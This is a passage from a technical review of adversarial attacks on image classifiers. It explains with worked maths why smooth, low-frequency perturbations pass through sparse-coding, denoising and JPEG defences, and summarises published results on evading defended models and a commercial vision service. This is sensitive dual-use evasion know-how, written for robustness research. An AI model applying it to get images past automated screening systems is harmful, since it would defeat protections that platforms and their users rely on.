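where training sets the balance $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1. The new layers come with adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks, adversarial training alone kept 42.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Adding ordinary sparse-coding layers brought this to 43.7%, and the modified layers reached 52.9%. The modification limits the influence of whatever the dictionary fails to rebuild. A perturbation that the dictionary rebuilds well leaves little discrepancy for the absolute error to limit, and Hou and colleagues did not test attacks restricted to smooth patterns.

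## Why a low-frequency perturbation survives reconstruction

None of the sparse-coding experiments so far restricted the attack to low frequencies, but the rebuilding step is simple enough to predict much of what such an attack would do. The prediction follows partly from linear algebra, because a defence that rebuilds an image from certain patterns lets through any perturbation made of the same patterns. It also relies on the observation that most of the patterns needed to rebuild photographs are smooth.

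### Perturbations made of the chosen atoms

Suppose a sparse coder has chosen a few atoms for a patch $x$, and let the matrix $D_S$ hold only those atoms. The closest patch they can form is the projection of $x$ onto their span, which is the set of all their combinations:

$$Px,\qquad P=D_S(D_S^{\top}D_S)^{-1}D_S^{\top}.$$

Now add a perturbation $\delta$ that doesn't change the choice of atoms. Because $P$ is linear,

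$$P(x+\delta)=Px+P\delta ,$$

and the classifier receives the clean rebuilt patch plus $P\delta$. If $\delta$ is itself a combination of the chosen atoms, then $P\delta=\delta$ and the whole perturbation gets through. If $\delta$ is perpendicular to all of them, it vanishes.

The l1 penalty doesn't alter this result. With the penalty, the rebuilt patch is

$$Px-\lambda D_S(D_S^{\top}D_S)^{-1}s ,$$

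where $s$ lists the signs of the nonzero weights. The second term shrinks the patch slightly but doesn't depend on $\delta$, so the clean and attacked versions still differ by exactly $P\delta$ while the atoms and signs stay the same. The step-by-step fit in D3, the defence that borrows patches from other photographs, is also linear while its choices hold. It is a true projection only if the chosen atoms are perpendicular, and otherwise it can remove part of a perturbation within their span.

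$P$ removes far more of the energy from noise with no preferred direction. If a patch has $N$ numbers and the coder uses $K$ atoms, $P$ keeps on average $K/N$ of the noise's energy. For D3 with four atoms in a 256-pixel patch, this fraction is 1/64.

An experiment by Sun and colleagues on CIFAR-10 fits this account. Under an ordinary FGSM attack with a stated l2 size of 0.08, their defence raised accuracy from 58.2% to 85.7%. They also used their knowledge of the dictionary to attack within the space of images that the defence can produce. At the same stated size, the defence raised accuracy only from 50.2% to 62.5%, so its benefit fell from about 27 points to 12. The paper describes the second attack in a single sentence and doesn't report the perturbations' frequencies, so this is evidence about perturbations built from the dictionary, which may not be smooth.

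Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who designed D3, measured the share of patches that come out practically the same with and without the perturbation. With two atoms per patch, the share was 88% when each atom came from its own dictionary and 80% when both came from the same one. This measure could directly test the prediction that a smooth perturbation gives a lower share than a noisy one of equal size, but they did not make that comparison.

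### A thresholding example

In this example, a clean patch has coefficients (10, 4, 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) on eight perpendicular atoms of length one. A soft threshold of 0.5 turns them into (9.5, 3.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The table shows what happens when an attacker adds 0.4 to one coefficient, which gives each of the three perturbations an l2 size of 0.4.

| Coefficient attacked | Its value, clean and attacked | After thresholding, clean and attacked | Change in the output |
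|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 4 and 4.4 | 3.5 and 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0 and 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Eighth | 0 and 0.4 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The threshold lowers the clean and attacked versions of the second coefficient by the same amount, so the difference between them survives in full. It removes any change smaller than 0.5 from each of the five empty coefficients, so a perturbation spread evenly over them disappears even if its total size is 1.1.

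The earlier row of four black and four white pixels shows the role of frequency. Its eight cosine coefficients, from the slowest wave to the fastest, are 1.41, −1.28, 0, 0.45, 0, −0.30, 0 and 0.25. A threshold of 0.5 keeps only the two slowest waves. Adding 0.2 to the fastest wave's coefficient doesn't change the output, while adding 0.2 to the second-slowest's changes it by 0.2. This row is only an illustration, but photographs also have large coefficients mostly at low frequencies. An attacker can therefore expect the coefficients of slow waves to be above the threshold without knowing the dictionary.

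### The gain of a linear denoiser

Autoencoders and other learned denoisers have no explicit threshold, but a simple model gives a similar result. Suppose the image's coefficient in some frequency band is a Gaussian random number with mean zero and variance $S$, and the training noise adds an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$. A linear denoiser multiplies the noisy coefficient by a factor $g$. Its average squared error is

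$$(1-g)^2S+g^2\sigma^2 ,$$

where the first term is the image content it loses and the second is the noise it keeps. The error is smallest at

$$g=\frac{S}{S+\sigma^2}.$$

The factor $g$ is the denoiser's gain, the fraction of a perturbation in a given frequency band that remains after reconstruction. The denoiser was trained to remove random noise, but because it is linear, it multiplies an adversarial perturbation by the same $g$. The formula is exact under the model's assumptions.

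With $\sigma^2=1$, a band with $S=100$ has a gain of 0.99, and a band with $S=0.01$ has a gain of about 0.01. If image variance falls as the square of frequency, these could be the first and hundredth waves of the same image:

| Wave number | Image variance $S$ | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 27 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Increasing the noise level moves the halfway point towards lower frequencies. Diffusion purification involves the same basic choice of noise level, but the noise schedule complicates it.

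A linear autoencoder trained without noise, with $k$ numbers in its latent vector, minimises squared error by keeping the $k$ directions in which the training images vary most and discarding the rest. Its gain therefore drops abruptly from 1 in the directions it keeps to 0 in the others. For photographs, the directions of greatest variance are mostly smooth patterns.

Real networks aren't linear, so no single gain describes them. *Rethinking the CSC Model for Natural Images* (Simon and Elad, 2019) describes the best possible denoiser for images made of a few atoms. It makes an estimate with each possible set of atoms and averages the estimates. The paper's formula weights each estimate by the prior probability of its atom set, but the exact weight is the probability of that set given the noisy image. This dependence on the image makes the denoiser non-linear. Over grass or brickwork, sets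 with fine-grained atoms become more probable, so more of a fine perturbation gets through there than over a clear sky.

A perturbation can also change which atoms the coder selects. Suppose a coder keeps only the larger of two coefficients, 1.00 and 0.95. Adding 0.1 to the second makes the coder switch, and the output moves from (1.00, 0) to (0, 1.05). A change of 0.1 in the input has become a change of about 1.45 in the output. This can happen in designs that keep only the top-ranked atoms, including D3.

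Solving the l1 objective exactly can't amplify a perturbation in this way. The discarded part of the patch is the nearest point to $x$ in the set of patches whose inner product with every atom is at most $\lambda$ in absolute value. Because that set is convex, two rebuilt patches are never further apart than the two inputs. For a fixed dictionary, the gain is therefore at most 1, even if the chosen atoms change.

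### What the front-end theorems prove

In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (2018), Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, proved that keeping only a few coefficients can greatly weaken l-infinity attacks on linear classifiers. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018) repeats the proofs and extends the argument to neural networks.

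The set-up assumes that an image of $N$ numbers is an exact combination of $K$ members $\psi_k$ of a basis, where all $N$ members are perpendicular and of length one. The defence computes all $N$ coefficients, keeps the $K$ largest and rebuilds the image from those. It keeps the same coefficients with and without an attack if

$$\frac{\lambda}{\epsilon}>2\max_k\|\psi_k\|_1 ,$$

where $\lambda$ now stands for the smallest nonzero coefficient of the clean image. The factor of 2 allows the attack to lower a kept coefficient and raise a discarded one at the same time. When the condition holds, the defence outputs $x+P\delta$, as in the projection argument.

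For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and no defence, the best attack changes every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, and moves the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. The papers treat $w$ as random, with independent entries that have mean and median zero, and prove two results for large $N$ and $K$:

- An attacker who knows the classifier but not the defence moves the score by only about $K/N$ as much as before.
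- An attacker who knows both moves it by at most about $K/N$ times a power of $\log N$, provided that the basis patterns are localised, with $\|\psi_k\|_1$ growing no faster than $\log N$.

The second attacker changes each pixel by $\epsilon$ according to the sign of $Pw$, the part of the weights that lies in the span of the kept patterns.

*Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi et al., 2018) tested the defence on MNIST digits, using wavelets, which are short wave patterns of various widths. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling 3s from 7s dropped from 98.2% to 0% under attack at $\epsilon=0.12$. Keeping 2% of the coefficients raised it to 97.3% against the attacker who didn't know the defence and 94.6% against the one who did. For a four-layer network on all ten digits, keeping 3% of the coefficients raised accuracy under the stronger attack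 from 8.9% to 84.0% at $\epsilon=0.25$.

These results don't rule out a smooth attack, because they assume localised patterns and low-frequency waves aren't localised. A pattern spread evenly over $N$ pixels has an l1 norm of $\sqrt N$, and a low-frequency cosine wave comes close to that. In a 224-by-224 image, a pattern spread evenly over the whole image has a norm of 224, while one spread evenly over an 8-by-8 area has a norm of 8. With $\epsilon=8/255$, an attacker can shift the full-image pattern's coefficient by 7.0 but the smaller pattern's by only 0.25. The group recommends wavelets over cosines for this reason. But a wavelet basis also needs coarse patterns to represent broad areas of light and dark, and the coarsest ones can cover most of the image.

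The other important assumption is that the weights are random. Random weights are unrelated to image content, so only a small part of them lies in the span of the kept patterns. A trained classifier relies on image content, and in these experiments the group had retrained it on sparsified images. If $w$ lies entirely in the span, then $Pw=w$ and the defence gives no protection against an attacker who knows it. The theorems therefore describe an average over classifiers with random weights and guarantee nothing about a particular classifier.

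Protection is also weaker if the limit is on the perturbation's l2 size. The best attack then points along $Pw$, so it lies in the span and passes through unchanged. It moves the score by $\epsilon\|Pw\|_2$, compared with $\epsilon\|w\|_2$ without a defence. For random weights, the ratio is about $\sqrt{K/N}$. Keeping 2% of the coefficients weakens the attack by a factor of about 7, compared with 50 for an l-infinity attacker who doesn't know the defence. The ideal estimate for D3 by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues contains the same square root and also depends on the classifier's sensitive directions having no special relation to the span.

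The extension to neural networks treats the network as linear near a given image. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions about random weights, a sufficiently small perturbation switches only a small fraction of the units in a network with one hidden layer. They do not claim that their attacks on networks are the best possible.

### Slow waves inside small patches

Most of these coders work on areas 4 to 16 pixels wide. Over such a short distance, a slow wave hardly changes, and it amounts to making the whole patch slightly lighter or darker. For a wave of period $T$ running in one direction, the share of its energy that goes into the averages of patches of width $P$ is

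$$\left[\frac{\sin(\pi P/T)}{P\,\sin(\pi/T)}\right]^2 ,$$

averaged over all positions. The periods in the table are the shortest ones in the low-frequency blocks described earlier for a 224-pixel image.

| Period of the wave | Patches of 4 pixels | Patches of 8 pixels | Patches of 16 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.6 pixels | 83% | 44% | 0.1% |
| 34.5 pixels | 96% | 84% | 47% |
| 74.7 pixels | 99% | 96% | 86% |

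The rest of a low-frequency wave is mostly a gentle slope across the patch. These shares are exact, but whether the shift in the patch's average survives depends on how the coder treats that average.

Image restoration methods commonly code each patch without its mean. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2014) describes subtracting the mean before coding and adding it back afterwards, which improves denoising. In a defence built this way, any perturbation of the mean would bypass the sparse code and reach the classifier intact.

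Convolutional coders often route more than the mean around the code. *Convolutional Dictionary Regularizers for Tomographic Inversion* (2018), on reconstructing images from scans, first splits off a smooth version of the picture and learns its filters only from the remaining detail, because convolutional codes represent the smooth part badly. Simon and Elad found the same split in the successful uses of convolutional sparse coding that they reviewed, such as sharpening and combining images. They explain that the smooth part is difficult to code because a smooth filter is almost identical to a copy of itself shifted by one pixel. For an 8-pixel filter with constant values, neighbouring copies overlap by 7/8, and the standard guarantee of a unique code then allows only one nonzero weight per neighbourhood.

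The published defences don't appear to use either shortcut. The pseudocode for D3 doesn't subtract a mean from the patch. Sun and colleagues describe a single set of filters for the whole image. Bakiskan and colleagues take inner products with the unaltered patch in both their 2020 and 2021 designs. These defences therefore have to represent a brightness shift using the atoms, as they do the rest of the image.

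How much of a brightness shift survives D3 depends on the patch. In a nearly flat area, the best-matching atom should also be nearly flat, so the shift lies close to the atom's span and almost all of it passes. In a strongly textured area, the first atom may contain little constant brightness, and the shift survives only if a later atom picks it up. This is inferred from the algorithm, and nobody has checked it by measuring brightness shifts before and after D3. Flat areas are common in photographs, and perturbations there are the easiest for a person to notice.

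### The deep image prior restores contours first

The deep image prior reconstructs an image without a dictionary or any training data. It starts with an untrained convolutional network $f_\theta$ and a fixed array of random numbers $z$, and adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reproduce the attacked picture:

$$\min_\theta \|f_\theta(z)-x_{\mathrm{adv}}\|_2^2 .$$

With enough steps, the network reproduces the whole picture, including the perturbation, so the defence relies on stopping early. Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2022) report in *Adversarial Example Defense via Perturbation Grading Strategy* that the network restores the main contours first, then the fine detail along with the perturbation. They stop after 400 steps. Their finding agrees with the original work on the method.

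A linear model illustrates why the order matters. If each step of the fit closes a fraction $c$ of the remaining error in some pattern, the gain for that pattern after $t$ steps is

$$1-(1-c)^t .$$

The gain after 400 steps is above 0.99 for a pattern with $c=0.02$ and 0.08 for one with $c=0.0002$. Both values are invented, but in this model, image content and a perturbation with the same pattern have the same gain whatever the value of $c$. A smooth perturbation would therefore reappear along with the image's contours, and stopping earlier would remove both.

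Zhu and colleagues estimate how noisy each image is and apply the deep image prior only to those whose estimated noise is above a threshold. All images then go through JPEG compression and a mirror flip. On ImageNet images that the undefended classifier had labelled correctly, the combined method kept 65% accuracy against PGD at 16/255, compared with 37% for JPEG compression alone. Against FGSM at the same size, the figures were 32% and 13%. The paper describes no attack that takes the defence into account.

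The noise estimate may be a weak point. It comes from patches with little high-frequency content, where any remaining irregularity is probably noise. A smooth perturbation adds almost no irregularity to such a patch, so the method would probably classify the picture as lightly perturbed and skip the deep image prior. Zhu and colleagues warn that stronger perturbations may enter the low-frequency range, where JPEG compression can't remove them, but they don't measure any spectra. Increasing a perturbation's amplitude adds to its low-frequency content but doesn't change its distribution across frequencies.

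### Quantising the coefficients

If the code contains only signs, as in the sign-based defence for CIFAR-10, the second coefficient in the thresholding example is encoded the same way whether it is 4 or 4.4, so the perturbation disappears. The projection argument doesn't apply here because the output no longer depends on the coefficient's magnitude.

*Polarizing Front Ends for Robust CNNs* (Bakiskan, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) observes that ideal polarization, in which every coefficient of a clean image lies far from every threshold, would eliminate perturbations completely. The paper develops a way to learn bases that come close to this and tests it on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Photographs contain a continuous range of brightness and texture, so some of their coefficients will inevitably fall near a threshold.

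In Bakiskan and colleagues' sign-based defence, an attack within the l-infinity limit can't reverse a sign but can still push an entry of the code across the threshold. An atom with equal entries measures a patch's average brightness. With a threshold of three times the maximum change and $\epsilon=8/255$, its entry in the code is nonzero if that average is at least 0.094 on a scale from 0 to 1. A uniform brightness shift of $\epsilon$ can change this entry only in quite dark patches, with an average brightness between 0.063 and 0.125. Quantising should therefore block many smooth perturbations that would pass through D3 or an l1 code, at least when they act through atoms like this one.

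The shift also changes the coefficients of other atoms that don't average to zero, so it can alter which coefficients rank among the 50 largest, even in a bright patch. In the group's tests, this selection seemed to matter more than the rounding. Removing the quantiser barely changed accuracy under the strongest attacks, whereas removing the random dropping of atoms lowered it from 39.5% to 34.7%. Removing the top-50 selection lowered it to 23.4%, though clean accuracy also fell from 80.1% to 65.7%. The attacks in these tests could use all frequencies. An attacker limited to slow waves can't adjust each patch separately and may find it harder to change the selection, but the group did not test this.

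Rounding reduces accuracy only slightly in this design, as clean accuracy was 81.7% without it. The front end as a whole reduces accuracy more, since an undefended classifier of the same type scored 93.1%.

### Filtering out the low frequencies

Removing an image's low frequencies would remove a low-frequency perturbation, but it would also remove content that is useful for recognition, as Yin and colleagues showed in a test on blurred photographs.

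A filter that only weakens the low frequencies has the same problem. If a band contains image content $s$ and a perturbation $\delta$, a linear filter with gain $g$ turns them into $gs$ and $g\delta$. Their ratio stays the same for any nonzero $g$, and a classifier retrained on the filtered images can learn to undo the weakening. Linear filtering helps only by reducing bands that contain much of the perturbation and little of the content the classifier needs, which is why it works against fine noise.

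A defence could subtract the average of each 8-pixel patch and not add it back. By the patch calculation above, this would remove 96% of the energy of a wave with a period of 75 pixels, from the photograph as well as from the attack. A classifier might tolerate losing this part of the photograph, since people and machines can recognise many objects from their outlines. But the subtraction would remove only 44% of the energy of a wave with a period of 16.6 pixels, so an attacker could switch to waves with somewhat shorter periods that would still survive most denoisers.

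When an attack and the image occupy the same frequency band, a defence needs some other property to separate them, such as whether a patch of shading fits the object and the lighting around it. A non-linear generative model could in principle learn to judge this, but many small changes in shading would also fit.

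## What attacks restricted to low frequencies achieved

In theory, a smooth perturbation should survive a reconstruction step that removes noise. Two early studies attacked defended classifiers with such perturbations, although neither used a sparse-coding defence. Guo and colleagues (2018) attacked classifiers behind JPEG compression and colour reduction. Sharma and colleagues (2019) attacked the preprocessing steps of the four best defences in the NeurIPS 2017 competition, one of them a learned denoiser.

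### Searching 1/64 of the space

Guo and colleagues first tested random noise on an undefended ResNet-50. They added perturbations of a fixed l2 length to 1,000 ImageNet pictures, drawing some from the full space of images and others from a low-frequency block. The low-frequency perturbations changed the classifier's prediction more often. They were most effective at a ratio of about $r=1/8$, which keeps 1/64 of the coefficients.

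They then ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses the classifier's gradient. To restrict it, they transformed the gradient into cosine coefficients and dropped those outside the block. The last column below gives the root mean squared error in brightness levels out of 256.

| Ratio $r$ | Attack success | Mean squared error | Typical change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.0000278 | 1.3 levels |
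| 1/8 | 100% | 0.0000694 | 2.1 levels |
| 1/16 | 95.5% | 0.000161 | 3.2 levels |
| 1/32 | 56.0% | 0.000156 | 3.2 levels |

At $r=1/8$ the attack still succeeded on every image, but the perturbation was about 1.6 times as long as without the restriction. At $r=1/32$ the attacker had only 147 numbers to adjust, and nearly half the attacks failed.

In the two experiments, smooth perturbations did better than unrestricted ones when drawn at random but worse when optimised. These results are compatible. The full space contains the low-frequency block, so the best perturbation in the full space is at least as good as the best smooth one. The full space also contains many useless directions, which an attacker can avoid by following the gradient. An attacker without a gradient has to guess, and guesses succeed more often in the smaller block.

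### Fewer queries, and a way past JPEG

The boundary attack relies on such guesses and uses only the label the classifier gives. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, takes a random sideways step, moves a little towards the original picture, and keeps the result only if the classifier is still wrong. Guo and colleagues changed the random step to contain only low frequencies. A search procedure chose $r$ for each image from four values between 1/4 and 1/32, because wide blocks gave faster early progress than narrow ones but stalled before getting as far.

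Restricting the attack to low frequencies reduced the median number of queries among successful runs on the undefended ResNet-50 from 4,020 to 1,128. A run counted as successful once the mean squared error fell below 0.001, a typical change of about eight brightness levels.

Part of this reduction in queries may have nothing to do with frequency. The ordinary attack makes two queries in each round, one after the random step and one after the move towards the original image. The low-frequency version used a fixed, large random step and needed only one query per round. That could account for up to a factor of two, though one query may be enough only because smooth steps succeed so often.

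A second attack, natural evolution strategies (NES), gives a cleaner comparison because its two versions differed only in whether their noise was restricted to low frequencies. NES estimates a gradient by querying the model on many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and comparing the losses. For targeted attacks, the low-frequency version reduced the median number of queries from 22,389 to 12,444 and raised the success rate within 100,000 queries from 94.7% to 98.6%.

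Guo and colleagues put a defence in front of the classifier, either JPEG compression at quality 75 or a reduction to 3 bits of colour per channel, which leaves eight levels. The ordinary boundary attack made no progress. The low-frequency version brought the mean squared error down to about 0.001 within 30,000 queries, without needing to know which defence was in place. The ordinary attack failed because its random steps were mostly of the kind that the defence removes. Lack of feedback was not the cause, since both attacks queried the complete defended system.

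The gain argument predicts this result, because JPEG discards fine detail. Colour reduction is harder to explain, because it rounds each pixel separately instead of filtering by frequency. Its eight allowed values are about 36 brightness levels apart, so most pixels still round to the same value after a change of eight levels. Perhaps a smooth perturbation pushes whole areas of similar colour over a rounding threshold together, while noise does this only to scattered pixels. Guo and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

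A low-frequency attack also worked against Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. In one example, it replaced the top label for a picture of a dog after about 1,000 queries, whereas the ordinary attack hadn't found a small enough perturbation after 8,000. This shows the method can work on a system whose classes and training data the attacker doesn't know, but a few example pictures aren't enough to estimate a success rate.

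### Four masks of equal size

A low-frequency attack changes two things at once, because it makes the perturbation smooth and also gives the attacker fewer numbers to search. Sharma and colleagues separated these with four masks that keep the same number of cosine coefficients:

- The low mask keeps the $n\times n$ block of slowest waves.
- The high mask keeps a border of the fastest waves along two edges of the coefficient grid.
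- The middle mask keeps a band between them, with equal numbers of slower and faster coefficients removed.
- The random mask keeps randomly chosen rows and columns, and its results are averages over three draws.

The images were 299 pixels wide, and with $n=128$ each of the four masks keeps 16,384 of the 89,401 cosine-transform coefficients per channel, or 18.3%. The low-frequency mask did better than the other three in every setting, so the smaller search space alone can't explain its success. Blurring the perturbation, or shrinking and re-enlarging it, gave the same trends, so the effect doesn't depend on the cosine transform.

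Sharma and colleagues defined "low" more broadly than Guo and colleagues did. With $n=128$, the shortest remaining period is 4.7 pixels, compared with 16.6 pixels for Guo and colleagues' $r=1/8$. Sharma and colleagues tried blocks down to $n=32$, where the shortest period is about 19 pixels, but they used $n=128$ for their detailed comparisons between models, so the perturbations in those comparisons were only moderately smooth.

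Sharma and colleagues used the momentum iterative method, which had placed first among the competition's attacks. It works like PGD but carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps. They ran it on 1,000 ImageNet-style test images from the competition's development kit. Untargeted attacks ran for one or ten steps with a perturbation limit of 16/255, and targeted attacks ran for ten steps with a limit of 32/255.

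### The best defences of 2017

Each of the top four defences placed a preprocessor in front of a group of classifiers that included the same adversarially trained version of Inception-ResNet-v2. Sharma and colleagues tested each preprocessor with that network alone, so their results apply to the preprocessors and not to the complete competition entries.

The winning preprocessor was a neural network trained to remove adversarial noise, and *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) reports that it won by a large margin. The second-placed defence randomly resized and padded the picture. The third sheared, shifted, zoomed and rotated it, and the fourth replaced each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood (a median filter).

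In the grey-box test, the low-frequency attack beat the unrestricted one by a wide margin in all three settings, averaged over the four defences. It succeeded exactly as often against the network with the winning denoiser as against the same network without it, even when the attack was targeted. Sharma and colleagues didn't measure how much of each perturbation passed through the denoiser, but the result is consistent with a gain close to 1 at low frequencies.

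Random resizing and rotation don't filter out any frequencies, so the gain argument doesn't apply to them. They mainly move the perturbation out of alignment with the picture, which affects low-frequency waves less. The correlation between a wave of period $T$ and a copy of itself shifted by $s$ pixels is $\cos(2\pi s/T)$. For a shift of two pixels, this is about 0.8 for a period of 19 pixels and −1 for a period of 4 pixels, where the shifted wave is the negative of the original.

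Sharma and colleagues also ran a black-box test, in which they transferred perturbations from four other models or groups of models to the five defended systems (the adversarially trained network alone and with each preprocessor). Untargeted attacks transferred much better with the low-frequency mask, but targeted attacks failed to transfer with or without it.

When the attacker had full access to the adversarially trained network and there was no preprocessor, the low-frequency mask helped one-step and targeted attacks. It didn't help ten-step untargeted attacks, which already succeeded consistently without it. The unrestricted attacker could also have found any of the low-frequency perturbations, so the mask helped by making the search faster.

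Attacks with the low-frequency mask were less effective against an undefended network than attacks with no mask, and they transferred no better between undefended networks. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the defended models were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones, and that much of their apparent robustness depended on attacks being noisy. They left open whether robustness at low frequencies is inherently difficult or whether adversarial training had produced too few smooth examples.

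The finding that restricting perturbations to low frequencies gives no advantage against undefended models applies only to attackers who have a gradient from the target or a substitute. By contrast, Guo and colleagues used the restriction in a query-based attack and reduced the number of queries needed against an undefended ResNet-50.

### Perlin noise and other smooth searches

Other groups reached similar results with Perlin noise, a computer-graphics method for drawing natural-looking textures such as clouds. In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) used it for the random steps of the boundary attack. They ran targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures against an undefended Inception-v3 network, with up to 15,000 queries each. Perlin noise raised the success rate from 33% to 57%, more than either of the other two aids they tried. Concentrating the changes where the starting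 picture and the original differed gave 44%, and adding gradients from another network gave 38%. All three together reached 85%. The limit on the size of the changes was fairly loose, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 13 brightness levels.

Brunner and colleagues also entered the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which tested attacks against the five best robust models on 64-pixel pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. As a trial, they submitted an attack that only guessed at random, with 1,000 guesses per picture. The median l2 size of the perturbation it needed was 11.15 with Gaussian noise and 4.28 with Perlin noise. The Perlin version was good enough for a top-ten place among untargeted attacks. According to Brunner and colleagues, most of the winning models used adversarial training and denoisers were absent, so the weakness extends beyond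 defences that filter the image.

*Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018) tested an attack that used no search. It generated 1,000 Perlin patterns, limited to 16 brightness levels, and applied each to 5,000 ImageNet pictures. The networks tested included the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 that Sharma and colleagues later used. For 79.4% of the pictures, at least one pattern made this network give a wrong answer, compared with 87.0% for the same network without adversarial training. The figures for random noise were 37.5% and 38.7% respectively, and both networks misclassified 20.1% of the unaltered pictures.

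Co and colleagues use "frequency" to mean how often edges follow one another in these patterns, which aren't low-frequency perturbations in the sense of the cosine transform. They passed the Perlin noise through a sine function, which produces distinct bands. Standard networks were most vulnerable to Perlin patterns with many narrow bands, while the adversarially trained network was most vulnerable to those with broad bands. Gabor noise, which consists of many small wave patches, gave similar results on the adversarially trained network, where the correlation between the wavelength and the share of pictures on which a pattern fooled the network was 0.90. That correlation was at least 0.52 on every network tested. Co and colleagues suspect that adversarial training used mostly high-frequency attacks, which would leave the network unprotected against broad patterns.

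Other restrictions on the search also save queries. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) confines it to a low-rank subspace, a small set of directions built with the help of methods that show which parts of an image influence a classifier. On a collection of bird photographs, the label-only attack HSJA needed about 10,000 queries to reduce accuracy from 100% to 66%, while the restricted version needed fewer than 1,000. A drop in query count alone is therefore weak evidence that smooth perturbations are special. The four equal masks and the stalled attack on JPEG are better evidence, because in both cases the result depended on the type of perturbation.

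### The useful frequencies depend on the pictures

The advantage disappeared on CIFAR-10. Sharma and colleagues attacked a well-known adversarially trained model with ten steps of PGD at 8/255, restricting the perturbation to smaller and smaller blocks of low frequencies. The table gives attack success rates.

| Block kept | White-box | Transfer from an adversarially trained model | Transfer from a standard model |
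|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (all) | 54.6% | 38.1% | 14.4% |
| 24 × 24 | 48.1% | 33.1% | 14.4% |
| 16 × 16 | 46.4% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 37.0% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| 4 × 4 | 26.5% | 20.0% | 14.0% |

The model misclassified 12.9% of clean images. If the success rates include those images, as the last column suggests, the attack accounts for only about half of the 26.5%. The fall in the white-box column is unsurprising, since each block lies inside the one above it. The transfer results also got worse with smoother perturbations, which is more informative because they could have improved, as they did for the defended models on ImageNet.

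Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the images, but Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that it depends on the dataset, not the image size. They measured which frequencies in a perturbation most influenced a classifier's output. For a standard CIFAR-10 model these were mostly high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted them towards low ones. For ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet they were low to middle frequencies even without adversarial training. When Maiya and colleagues shrank the ImageNet images and trained new models on them, the pattern stayed much the same.

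The shrinking test measures the model's sensitivity, not the success of attacks, so it doesn't fully settle the question. Maiya and colleagues also define low frequency broadly. They number the frequencies from 0 to 63 and call roughly the first half low, while the block at $r=1/8$ holds only 1/64 of the coefficients.

Another of their experiments suggests why datasets differ. They trained models on pictures from which they had randomly deleted 90% of the frequencies in the lowest quarter, then tested them on normal pictures. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 model can evidently learn to classify pictures without most of the low frequencies, but an ImageNet model depends on them, so an attacker can exploit them.

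Later work agrees about larger images but not entirely about CIFAR-10. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that standard CIFAR-10 models are sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while Tiny ImageNet models are much more vulnerable to low ones. It also found that both the dataset and the model's own preference for certain frequencies matter. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) describes the literature as contradictory and cites 2023 work in which attacks on low and high frequencies together did better.

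The best frequency range for an attack also depends on what the defence removes. Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System*, wanted perturbations that would protect people's photographs from face recognition even after a website had compressed them. They numbered the frequencies from 1 (the lowest) to 112. Their face-recognition model relied mainly on the first 20 and to a notable degree on the next 20, while JPEG compression mostly weakened those above 50. Perturbations restricted to the lowest frequencies would therefore miss a useful range that survives compression, so they designed theirs to cover both low and middle frequencies.

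### How visible the perturbations are

At 16/255, the low-frequency perturbations of Sharma and colleagues were visible in all the blocks up to $n=128$, although a standing woman was still recognisable. Co and colleagues observed that low-frequency patterns stand out more than high-frequency ones of equal size. Maiya and colleagues, however, call low-frequency perturbations imperceptible on the larger datasets, and Guo and colleagues say the same of theirs.

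Much of the disagreement about how visible the changes are probably comes from differences in their size. Maiya and colleagues used a limit of 4/255 in their ImageNet experiments, a quarter of the competition's limit. In the white-box attack by Guo and colleagues at $r=1/8$, the typical change was only about two brightness levels. All these judgements rest on example pictures, and none of the four papers reports testing whether viewers could spot the changes.

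The competition results show that the defences failed within the limit they were built for, but not that an attacker could have got past them unnoticed. Low-frequency attacks may also owe part of their advantage to the l-infinity limit, which lets a smooth attack change the image more visibly. The JPEG experiment is less open to this criticism, because both versions of the boundary attack had to reach the same mean squared error. But mean squared error, like the l-infinity norm, ignores where the changes lie, and a fair comparison would match the two kinds of perturbation by how easily people notice them.

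The visibility of a perturbation matters less when nobody looks at the images. A website that automatically screens millions of uploads may accept a photograph with faint patches of colour, which could be mistaken for poor lighting or heavy compression.

### When the attacker has gradients

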